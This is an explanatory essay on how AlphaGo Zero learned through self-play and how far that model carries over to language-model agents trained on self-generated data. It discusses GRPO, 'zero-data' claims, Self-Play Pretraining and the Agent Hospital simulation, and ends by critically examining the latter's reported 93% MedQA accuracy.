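# Training language-model agents on self-generated data in simulated environments: the AlphaGo Zero analogy and its limits

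## How AlphaGo Zero learned, and what it relied on

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and compete for territory. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published it in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and trained only on games against itself. Within six weeks it was beating all its predecessors.

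Researchers have since tried to repeat the feat with language models. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a language-model agent is one that can also take actions, such as running programs, searching the web, or playing the doctor in a simulated hospital. Training these agents has relied on text and demonstrations that people wrote, and good human text is finite. So since 2024 many groups have trained agents on data the agents generate in simulated environments, which are programs that take an agent's actions and return what happens next. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places its own system of this kind in a line of self-play programs that runs back through AlphaGo Zero's successor to backgammon software of the 1990s. Whether the comparison holds depends on what AlphaGo Zero did.

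### Policy, value and reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it faces a situation (the state), takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. Nobody tells it which action was right. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time.

Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a robot that collects empty cans. At each step the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its charger, and its reward is the number of cans it collects. Searching brings in the most cans but drains the battery, and the robot loses reward if the battery runs out and someone has to rescue it.

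The robot's *policy* gives the probability of each of its three actions at a given battery level. The *value* of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there on. Value depends on the policy. For example, a low battery hardly reduces the value if the robot goes home to charge, but reduces it a lot if the robot keeps searching.

A *value estimate* is a learned guess at that number. It helps most when rewards come late. In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, perhaps two hundred moves after the mistake that decided it. A program with a good value estimate can detect at move 60 that it is losing.

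Game programs had long combined a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores positions. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and finds it in Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Older search methods tried every move. Monte Carlo tree search, which was introduced in 2006, samples some lines of play and skips others, and it worked much better in Go. AlphaGo Zero kept the two-part design but replaced the handwritten evaluation rules of earlier programs with a neural network.

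### One cycle of training

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) describes a cycle that AlphaGo Zero repeats throughout training.

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network, which takes as input the current board position, the seven before it, and whose turn it is. The network has two outputs. The policy, **p**, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The other output, *v*, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player about to move. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights (θ), start out random, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

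Before each move the program searches. It runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in all. Each one starts at the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for exploring:

U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

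Here P is the probability the network gave move *a* in position *s*, N is the number of simulations that have already taken that move, and c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The bonus is large for moves with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits increase. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program passes the resulting *v* back up the path to update the averages. Other Go programs evaluated such positions by playing fast, random games to the end. AlphaGo Zero uses the network's evaluation instead, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program.

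The program then converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, **π**. Suppose the network gives three moves 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search visits them 400, 1,100 and 100 times because it finds a problem with the first move. Then **π** is about 25%, 69% and 6%. Silver and colleagues report that **π** usually selects much stronger moves than **p** does. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks at random in proportion to **π** so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most-visited move. It also mixes some noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that any move might be tried.

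The program plays both sides in this way until both pass, one resigns, or the game reaches 722 moves. A fixed rule decides the winner, and every position in the game gets a label *z*: +1 if the player to move there went on to win, −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the weights to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If *v* was 0.2 and the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The middle term, the cross-entropy, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. In the invented example it is 1.10, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.78 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term, with c set to 0.0001, penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its training games. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce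 better targets for the next round of training.

The best network so far generated AlphaGo Zero's training games, in batches of 25,000. After every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind's system took a snapshot of the network in training and played it against the best network in a 400-game match. The snapshot replaced the best network only if it won more than 55% of the games. This margin was meant to prevent a snapshot from replacing the best network by luck. A snapshot of exactly equal strength would pass about one time in fifty, by a binomial calculation.

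In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of the program. They trained it without the test, generating every game with the latest network, and it still reached superhuman play.

### How strong it became

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the time controls of the Lee Sedol match, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

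A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. The match is imperfect evidence about whether that head start helps, because Master also used handcrafted board features and random playouts, which AlphaGo Zero did without.

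Silver and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, in which they trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. It remained better at predicting professionals' moves (54.3% correct, against 49.0% for the network trained by self-play), so at least in Go, predicting human moves well is different from playing well. AlphaGo Zero also learned skills in an unusual order. It learned "ladders", capturing sequences that human beginners meet in their first lessons, late in its training.

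For language models, the most relevant result may be the network's rating without search. The paper reports strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. After 29 million games, the full program reached 5,185. The same network, playing its top choice without looking ahead, reached 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version, which used search.

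### What people built in

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that their program did use, meaning the items that someone would have to replace before it could learn another game:

- The rules. The program has the legal moves in every position, the position that follows each move, and the conditions that end a game.
- The scoring method. Training used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a mechanical procedure that gives a result wherever the game stops. The rules that human players use leave the score undefined if play ends before the boundaries of territory are settled.
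- The shape of the board. The network reads the position as a 19 × 19 image, and its architecture suits a grid.
- The symmetries. Rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing that matters, so each position yields eight training examples. Swapping the colours changes nothing either, apart from the points White receives for moving second.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought this list too short. The AlphaGo Zero paper says that the program started *tabula rasa* (as a blank slate). In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) replied that programmers had built in the tree search by hand. They had also chosen convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board, because these suit Go. He added that most of the paper's seventeen authors knew the game well, including Fan Hui, a former European champion. Marcus also pointed to DeepMind's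 earlier Atari program, which had no built-in rules or tree search. He suspected that it would fail at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the additional structure. He had no test of the Atari program on Go to cite, so this inference is a reasonable conjecture.

AlphaZero did not use the Go board's symmetries, yet it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It also mastered chess and shogi (Japanese chess), whose rules Silver and colleagues consider a worse fit for this kind of network. The method therefore depends less on facts about Go than Marcus suggested. But in all three games, AlphaZero relied on a search, a grid-reading network and the exact rules, none of which it learned from self-play. It also used 5,000 of Google's chips just to generate games. The "Zero" in the name is accurate in that the system trained on no human games, but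 Marcus is right that it poorly describes how much people contributed.

### Six conditions

Much of AlphaGo Zero's success depended on six features of its situation, each of which may be absent when the learner is a language model and the task is not a board game.

1. **An exact simulator.** The rules of Go fit in a short program, which returns the correct next position for any legal move. Every line the search explores is therefore one that could occur in a real game. The program can also generate as many games as the hardware allows.

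2. **An exact final score.** Every game ends in a win or a loss under a mechanical rule. A player cannot raise its score by making a bad position look good, because no judge is there to impress.

3. **An opponent of matching strength.** The opponent is the program itself. It plays randomly when the learner plays randomly and improves at the same pace, so the games are rarely hopeless and rarely trivial.

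4. **A search that outplays the bare network.** The network always has something better than itself to imitate, which is where each round's improvement comes from. The 2,130 Elo points between the network alone and the network with search show how large that margin still was at the end of training.

5. **A random start.** The weights held nothing from human play. Whatever the program knew about Go at the end, beyond the listed items, came out of its own games.

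6. **A two-player zero-sum game.** One side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, and for games like this there is a mathematical argument that self-play can approach a strategy no opponent can exploit.

These conditions are not all required in the same sense. Without the exact score, the labels *z* are wrong and the network learns the wrong thing. Learning may well succeed without the random start, since Master started from human games and became superhuman, but DeepMind could not then claim that the system learned without human knowledge. DeepMind did not remove the conditions one at a time to see which were essential. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which both players see everything, and add that closely related algorithms have worked in video games, robotics and industrial control. A language-model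 project that lacks one of the conditions might find a substitute, but the substitute would have to do the same job.

### Agents made from language models

A language model already has the form of a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, much as AlphaGo Zero's network assigns one to every point on the board. To make the model an agent, developers wrap it in a program, often called a harness. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there.

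In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the environment is a program with two functions. `reset()` starts an episode and returns the opening situation, and `step()` takes an action and returns the new situation, a reward, and whether the episode has ended. Their smallest example is a word-guessing game in which the agent has six tries at a five-letter word, gets feedback on each letter, and receives a reward of 1 for the right word and 0 otherwise. Go would fit the same interface, and so would a simulated office or clinic, provided someone can write down what `step()` should return. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on such environments.

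An agent of this kind can improve in two ways. Training can change the model's weights, as it did in AlphaGo Zero, which affects everything the model does afterwards, including tasks the training wasn't aimed at. Or the weights can stay fixed, making it a *frozen model*, while the agent saves notes, worked cases or rules of thumb as text, and the harness retrieves the relevant ones when a similar task comes up. Stored text is easy to add, inspect and delete if it proves wrong, but it helps only when the harness finds it and the model uses it. Liu and colleagues similarly regard the gains from better harnesses as tied to each hand-built harness. AlphaGo Zero has only a weak counterpart to stored text. During a game, it keeps the part of its search tree below the move just played and discards the rest. Everything that lasted from one game to the next went into the weights.

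Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common method for changing a language model's weights. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a verifier checks each answer and gives the attempt a reward rᵢ. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one batch can change the model, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. The older method, PPO, trained a second network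 of similar size to estimate values, but GRPO uses the group's average instead and doesn't need that network. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, an attempt's score therefore depends entirely on how it compares with the other attempts at the same problem. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, their rewards are identical, so the model can't learn anything from comparing them.

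This can work very well. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that GRPO, with 16 attempts per question and rule-based checks of the final answers, raised a model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its training signal is less precise than AlphaGo Zero's. The search in Go gave the network a separate target for every move, while GRPO in its basic form gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a decisive step and a pointless detour are reinforced equally if the answer is right. DeepSeek's attempts could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, describes the same difficulty of identifying which tokens mattered in attempts of more than 100,000 tokens.

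## What "no human labels" leaves in place

The "zero" in AlphaGo Zero meant that the system trained on no human games. Language-model projects make similar claims, such as "zero data", "data-free" and "no human labels", and these can be true even when most of what the system learned came from people. A *human label* is an answer, score or demonstration that a person supplied for a particular training example, such as a doctor's diagnosis attached to a practice case or a rater's thumbs-up on a reply. A model trained without human labels may still have been pretrained on medical textbooks, or trained with a scoring rule that a person wrote once and a computer applied to a million examples.

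### Five things people may supply

- The starting knowledge. This is what the model learned before the training in question began. AlphaGo Zero had none, while a large language model has usually read trillions of words of human text.
- The problems. These are the positions, questions or patients that the agent practises on.
- The answers. Each problem may come with its correct result, and sometimes with the worked steps that lead there.
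- The verifier. Something has to decide whether an attempt is right: a scoring rule, a code interpreter, a proof checker, an answer key or another model.
- The rules of the environment. These determine what happens after each action, such as which stones come off the board or how a simulated patient responds to a drug.

"No human labels" refers to the answers and to any scores that people give case by case. The other four may all come from people. The claim also tends to cover only the last stage of training. A model that has read thousands of solved exercises online has seen many human demonstrations, even if its later practice includes none. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines "zero-data" self-play as starting from "nothing but a base model", which is a language model that has finished pretraining, the stage in which it learns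 to predict human text.

Some projects start from a model already tuned to follow instructions. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* reports experiments on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had trained on human text before that tuning. The method lets a model improve without *additional* data, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests.

### Self-generated data and its neighbours

In reinforcement learning the model always generates its own attempts, but people often write the problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME result in the previous section, is an example. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, skipping the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. The model wrote its own reasoning, and a rule compared its final answer with the known one. Because the rule ignored the reasoning, the model could work in whatever way led to right answers.

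R1-Zero therefore used human labels, in the form of final answers, but no human-written reasoning. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier "zero" methods for still needing collections of questions and answers that people had curated.

In distillation, a student model trains on the output of a stronger one, as when DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on text written by its R1 model. Nobody labels the examples by hand, so distillation can meet the "no human labels" standard. But the student gains an ability the teacher already had, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model can improve by itself. Distillation is easy to confuse with self-improvement because a stronger model that plays the patient, writes the problems or grades the answers can pass some of its knowledge to the learner through the questions and marks. A clean test of learning from self-generated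 data would use the same model, or its own earlier versions, in every role that a program doesn't fill.

The table below compares AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero and three other systems on the five parts. In Agent Hospital, doctor agents practise on simulated patients. In Absolute Zero, one model both writes and solves programming problems. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trains a model from random weights on the output of computer programs.

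| System | Starting knowledge | Problems | Answers | Verifier | Rules of the environment | What "zero" omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None (random weights) | Positions from its own games | None; only the game's result | Go's scoring rule | Rules of Go, programmed by people | Human games |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Human text | Written by people | Known final answers | Rule that compares answers, or tests that run the code | Little beyond the question itself | Worked solutions |
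| Agent Hospital | Human text | Patients that a language model generates, using medical knowledge | The disease assigned to each patient | Match with that disease | A hospital designed by people, with a language model playing the patients | Diagnoses that doctors label by hand |
| Absolute Zero | Human text | Written by the model | Computed by running code | Python interpreter | The Python language | Curated questions and answers |
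| Self-Play Pretraining | None (random weights) | Output of programs that a model writes | The next byte of that output | Prediction error | A small programming language designed by people | All natural data, except in choosing settings |

Only AlphaGo Zero and Self-Play Pretraining start from random weights, and neither is a language-model agent. In the three systems that use a working language model, that model was trained on human text.

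### Why agents start from human text

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because a Go game between two random players still has a winner, so even its first games gave the network a correct result to learn from.

A model that produces random text earns almost no reward. The word-guessing game from the previous section has 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) possible five-letter strings, so an agent typing at random would win about one game in two million with its six tries. Most useful tasks are far harder. If a model chooses each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it will produce a particular ten-token command once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Because virtually every attempt would fail, GRPO would in practice never start learning.

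Pretraining on human data gives reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce. A model that has read English and Python mostly produces real words and valid commands, so some of its attempts succeed. DeepSeek's base model scored 15.6% on AIME before any reinforcement learning with GRPO. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues for moving beyond human data but acknowledges that strong priors from that data reduced the need for exploration.

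The drawback is that the model's inventions also draw on its training text. The patients it makes up will tend to resemble the cases in that text, with common diseases over-represented and poorly documented ones missing or wrong. If the same model then judges the treatment, it may repeat its own error. The training text similarly biases which methods the model tries. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a method that the model tries once in a hundred attempts, but one that it would try once in a billion will probably never earn a reward.

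How restrictive this limit is depends on the task and the verifier. It was not very restrictive in Go. AlphaGo Master started by copying human moves but still became superhuman, because its reward came from winning and nothing required it to keep playing the moves it had copied.

### Starting with no natural data

Self-Play Pretraining tests how much a model can learn about human text, images and sound without training on any of them. It uses two small transformers that both start from random weights. The *generator* writes programs, and the *learner* learns to predict each byte of the programs' output from the bytes before it. Since bytes can encode text, images and sound, the same learner can be tested on any of them.

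The programs are written in a language with 18 instructions for moving along a row of memory cells, changing their contents, repeating steps and printing. In principle, the language can express any computation. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so even a randomly initialised generator produces data for the learner. This avoids the problem with random text, where nearly every attempt is worthless.

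The generator needs a reward for writing *useful* programs. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a generator could maximise that by printing random bytes, which stay hard forever and teach nothing. They chose this reward instead:

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

Here y is the program's output and ∇L(y) is the gradient of the learner's prediction error, which gives the direction in which y would push the learner's weights. The bracket (θ_past − θ_now) compares the current weights with those from halfway through training so far, so at round 1,000 it uses the weights from round 500. P scales each weight by the size of the optimiser's steps. The reward is large when new data would push the weights strongly in the direction they have already been moving. It is small for output the learner already predicts well, which produces almost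 no push, and for random bytes, which push the weights in directions unrelated to the learner's progress.

The generator then learns through a version of GRPO. It also revisits old programs and tries small mutations of good ones. By round 512, Cowsik and colleagues found programs that printed Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. They found none of these in 164 million programs drawn at random from the same language.

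The learner improved on natural data too. Cowsik and colleagues measure its loss in bits per byte. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible byte values gives a loss of 8, and perfect prediction gives 0. With one million parameters (adjustable weights), an ensemble of four learners reached 5.34 on web text. Learners that trained on random programs, without an adapting generator, reached only 7.75, so self-play made a large difference.

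With more computing power, C, the loss fell along a curve of this form:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the floor that the loss approaches, and α controls how fast the gap above it closes. For web text α was 0.123, which means that ten times the compute removes about 25% of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes about 280 times the compute. Published values for models that train on text directly range from 0.048 to 0.099. The exponent measures how quickly each method approaches its own floor, and the floor is higher for a model that never sees text, so the larger exponent does not make self-play the better way to learn English.

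Cowsik and colleagues explain the floor by dividing what there is to learn into two parts. Universal structure, such as repetition, nesting and recursion, turns up in many kinds of data, and programs can supply it. Contingent information is specific to one world, such as which sounds English uses for "water" or what the capital of France is. In their model, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

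where N is the size of the model, D_c the effective amount of contingent information and D_u the effective amount of universal structure. The constants here are separate from those in the previous formula. Self-play can increase D_u for as long as the compute lasts, but D_c stays where it was. The paper accordingly says that the method is no replacement for natural data.

The result is far from a usable language model. A loss of 5.34 bits is like choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes each time. A table of how often each character occurs in English prose would do better, at roughly 4.5 bits, and large models trained on human text achieve less than 1. The bigger learners improve on 5.34, but all of them have under 25 million parameters, about a fifth of the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. On text and code, self-play also did worse than training on random artificial grammars,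 whose nested structure people had designed to suit language. It did better than the grammars on images, music and speech.

The learner did pick up some general skills. Given a few examples in its input, it could reverse a string or work out that the third number was the sum of the first two. Its weights are also a useful starting point for ordinary training. A 24.4-million-parameter model that started from them converged after 320 million tokens of audio, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. The gap in loss between the two models was much smaller at the end of training than at the start, and the comparison leaves out the compute spent on self-play.

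Even here, people's data had some influence. The learner never trained on natural data, but Cowsik and colleagues used its loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They also added ten of the 18 instructions as shortcuts for patterns that human programmers often use in such languages. These contributions are small compared with pretraining on the internet, and the experiment is still a strong demonstration that some of what helps predict text can come from compute alone.

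### Should agents discard human data?

David Silver led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In their essay, they argue that the human data that could still improve a strong model is running out in mathematics, coding and science. They add that imitation can't supply a theorem nobody has discovered, and that a fixed recipe for synthetic data won't help for long because the agent will outgrow it. They conclude that agents should learn mainly from experience, meaning data from their own interaction with an environment, because this data can become harder as the agent improves.

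Silver and Sutton also favour *grounded rewards*, which come from what happens after an agent acts, such as a material's measured strength, a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam result. If an expert instead decides in advance whether a plan is good, the agent can't benefit from a plan that the expert fails to appreciate. They argue that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. Getting past each stage took experiments, and more text from the same period would not have been enough.

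This is a good argument for grounded rewards, but it doesn't show that an agent should start without human data. One of the main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, roughly a thousandth of the eventual total, and then generated a hundred million more with a proof checker.

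A grounded reward can also rely on human labels. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake tasted good as grounded, because the user has eaten the cake, but they count an expert's opinion of the recipe as prejudgement. In both cases, a person scores a particular example. Silver and Sutton also suggest using feedback from users to adjust which measurements the agent pursues, partly so that people can correct a badly chosen goal.

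Ineffable Intelligence, the London start-up that Silver left DeepMind to lead in January 2026, takes a more radical position. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin), an announcement by the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes the company's planned system as a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience: "No pre-training. No imitation." *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026), a *Fortune* article, illustrates the case for discarding human knowledge with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it later proved important to AlphaGo's win. Human raters might have trained the program to avoid such moves. But that version of AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games, so although move 37 is evidence against relying on human judges, it doesn't count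 against starting from human data.

Ineffable has plenty of money to test its approach. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that four of the six new "cofounders" had worked with Silver at Google DeepMind. As of early December 2026, Ineffable does not appear to have published any research, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, treats its first result as still to come.

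One reason to start from human data is that nothing determines what English words mean in the way that the rules of Go determine which moves win. Enough search can in principle discover everything about Go from its rules. Two randomly initialized models that talked only to each other might develop a private code, but no amount of compute would turn it into English. Learning without human data can also be very slow. Evolution produced intelligence without any text to learn from, but it took billions of years, followed by thousands of years of human culture. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an August 2026 blog post replying to Silver and Sutton, adds that people learn much of what they know from others, through language. An agent trained without human text would have to rediscover this knowledge for itself.

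Self-play projects have so far mostly started from a pretrained model. Cowsik and colleagues name only one earlier exception among the projects they review, and it dealt with formal mathematics. An agent that has to talk to patients or use office software in the next few years seems to need a model trained on human data as its starting point. Intelligence in general may not require one, since an agent could learn contingent facts by acting in a world that contains them. Huang and Lin write of "a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, its builders must put the facts in, so human knowledge enters through the rules of the environment instead of the training text.

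## Agent Hospital: doctor agents trained on simulated patients

Medical facts are easier to put into a simulation than most other facts because many of them are already written down. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated hospital built with facts about each disease from an online encyclopedia. Language models play the patients, nurses and doctors, and the doctor agents improve by treating these simulated patients. The group, based at Tsinghua University in Beijing, released the first version of the paper in May 2024. Version 3 covers many more diseases and reports different experiments.

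Li and colleagues compare their training method, MedAgent-Zero, to AlphaGo Zero. The "Zero" means that it uses no manually labelled data. They expect the doctor agents to keep improving as AlphaGo Zero did, and suggest that this could produce superhuman AI doctors if skills from the simulation carry over to real medicine.

### One simulated patient

Agent Hospital looks like a video game on screen and has 16 areas, including a triage station, consultation rooms and a pharmacy. Simulated patients fall ill at home, describe their symptoms to a nurse, register, see a doctor, have tests, collect medicine and come back if they don't recover. Training depends on three of the doctor's decisions: which tests to order, which disease to diagnose and which treatment to recommend.

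One of the patients is Kenneth Morgan, a 55-year-old with high blood pressure who wakes up with red, painful, blistered skin. His case came about in this order:

1. The program chose a disease, shingles.
2. A language model, guided by the encyclopedia's facts about shingles, wrote the patient's basic details. It could make him 55 because shingles is more common after 50.
3. The model wrote his medical history. Here it could use the fact that shingles is more likely in people who have had chickenpox.
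4. It wrote his symptoms, and then the reports of his medical tests.
5. A "quality control agent" checked the case against the encyclopedia.
6. The doctor agent received his details, history and symptoms, but not the name of the disease. It chose tests, read the reports and made a diagnosis.
7. The program compared the diagnosis with the disease from step 1.

Kenneth Morgan's symptoms were generated from a disease chosen in advance, so the correct diagnosis was already known. Writing plausible symptoms for a known disease is fairly easy compared with working out a disease from symptoms. Similarly, anyone can create a factoring problem with a known solution by multiplying two large primes. Li and colleagues can therefore generate as many cases with known diagnoses as they can pay for.

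The weakness is that writing a patient, unlike multiplication, is inexact. A fever and a dry cough fit several respiratory infections, so a doctor agent may be marked wrong for a reasonable diagnosis that differs from the answer key. The program also decides how often each disease appears, and these rates may not match what real doctors see.

The doctor agent's instructions also include something a real doctor wouldn't have, a list of candidate tests or diseases for its department, though it can propose something else if none fits. Version 3 has 339 diseases in 21 clinical departments, or about 16 per department. If the lists cover only those diseases, a diagnosis is closer to a multiple-choice question than to an open consultation.

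### Learning without changing the model

The doctor agents run on frozen OpenAI models, so MedAgent-Zero stores everything they learn as text, in two places.

When the agent answers correctly, the program saves the patient's description and the answer in the *case library*. When the agent is wrong, the model compares its answer with the correct one and writes a general rule for avoiding the error. The agent then tries the same patient again using the rule. If the new answer is right, the program keeps the rule in the *rule library*; otherwise it discards it. This is a weak test, since a rule that fixes one case may mislead the agent on the next. An appendix to version 3 describes a different check, in which a rule has to lead to the right diagnosis on questions drawn from medical documents.

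When a new patient arrives, the program looks for similar material in both libraries. It converts the new question into a list of numbers, **a**, that represents its meaning, and compares this with the list **b** for each stored question:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The result is close to 1 when two questions have a lot in common and lower when they have less. The program adds the best matches to the model's instructions. For Kenneth Morgan, it found an earlier patient with similar symptoms and test reports whom the agent had correctly diagnosed with shingles. It also found a rule that people over 50 are likely to get the disease.

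That rule shows that much of the learning comes from the encyclopedia. The model used the encyclopedia's fact about age to write patients, and the doctor agent recovered the fact from them. A simpler way to give the agent the same fact would be to put the encyclopedia entry in its instructions. Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with this method, so it is hard to tell how much the simulated practice adds to what the encyclopedia already provides.

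The agents also learn through what the paper calls reading. A language model turns medical documents into multiple-choice questions, which go into the case library with the simulated patients. This makes the later exam results harder to interpret.

The general approach, which Li and colleagues call Simulacrum-based Evolutionary Agent Learning (SEAL), is to simulate a workplace and let agents collect experience there. Li and colleagues suggest a virtual court as another use. Developers can attach the libraries to a newer model without repeating the training.

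### Results on simulated patients

The first version of the paper tested the method on eight respiratory diseases, with 10,000 simulated patients for training and 500 others for testing. After training, the doctor agents chose the right examination for 88% of the test patients, the right diagnosis for 95.6% and the right treatment for 77.6%.

In version 3, each clinical department has 20,000 training patients and 200 test patients. Average accuracy across departments rose from 66.1% to 98.8% in choosing examinations and from 77.0% to 95.3% in diagnosis, and every department improved on both tasks. The most striking example in the main text is rheumatic heart disease, which the agent diagnosed correctly 9% of the time with GPT-3.5 alone and 82% of the time after training. The gain for cardiology as a whole was smaller, from 68% to 93.5%.

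These large improvements show that a frozen model can get much better at a task by storing and retrieving text. But the same process generated the training and test patients. With 20,000 patients spread over about 16 diseases, an agent sees each disease more than a thousand times, always as this generator describes it. Some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the generator's patterns. In psychiatry, for instance, accuracy in choosing examinations rose from 23.5% to 99.5%. The agent probably learned which of several defensible choices the answer key counted as correct, since a model trained on as much medical text as GPT-3.5 was unlikely to start out that poor at choosing psychiatric examinations.

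Improvement was fastest at the start. In the longest run, the respiratory department treated 50,000 patients. Its diagnostic accuracy began at about 66%, rose steeply over the first 10,000 patients and then rose slowly. The agent writes rules only after mistakes, so it has fewer occasions to write them as it improves. Li and colleagues also found that new and valid rules became harder to obtain.

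Progress wasn't always steady. In cardiology, accuracy dropped markedly between 12,000 and 14,000 patients before recovering, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agent had stored some unhelpful rules. In the respiratory run, the trend changed slightly at around 30,000 patients. They think an update to OpenAI's service may have caused this, which would mean that the supposedly frozen model changed partway through the experiment.

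### The 93% result

The project's best-known result, reported in the first version of the paper, is 93.06% accuracy on real exam questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The institute's own summary, *AIR Creates a Virtual Hospital, Enabling AI Doctors to Self-Evolve* (Institute for AI Industry Research, 2024), correctly states that this is the accuracy on MedQA's *respiratory* questions and that it beat the best existing methods.

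There were 72 such questions, and the agent answered 67 correctly, one more than the best rival method, which scored 91.67%. The sample is so small that a standard 95% interval for the agent's own score runs from about 85% to 97%.

The result is weaker still because the researchers chose how many training cases to use by looking at the score on these same 72 questions. Accuracy fell between 2,000 and 4,000 cases, so the choice of stopping point mattered. Picking the highest score from a curve that rises and falls tends to overstate accuracy, and here one question was enough to decide the ranking.

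The other problem is that the agent's case library for the exam questions came from medical documents, not from simulated patients. At most, the simulated patients contributed the written rules. The 93.06% is thus the score of a strong language model with a library of textbook questions and some rules, and it doesn't isolate the effect of practising in the hospital.

Press coverage was often less careful. Healthcare IT News' *'Self-evolving' virtual hospital concept in China to go public in 2025* gave the 88%, 95.6% and 77.6% as the agents' accuracy in "examining, diagnosing, and treating patients", without mentioning in that sentence that the patients were simulated. RADII's *Agent Hospital* described AI as "now handling the bulk of real patients".

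The agents answered 72 practice-style questions about one group of diseases. Other reports incorrectly described this as passing the US licensing exam with a score of 93%. The real exam has three parts, each with hundreds of questions covering all of medicine.

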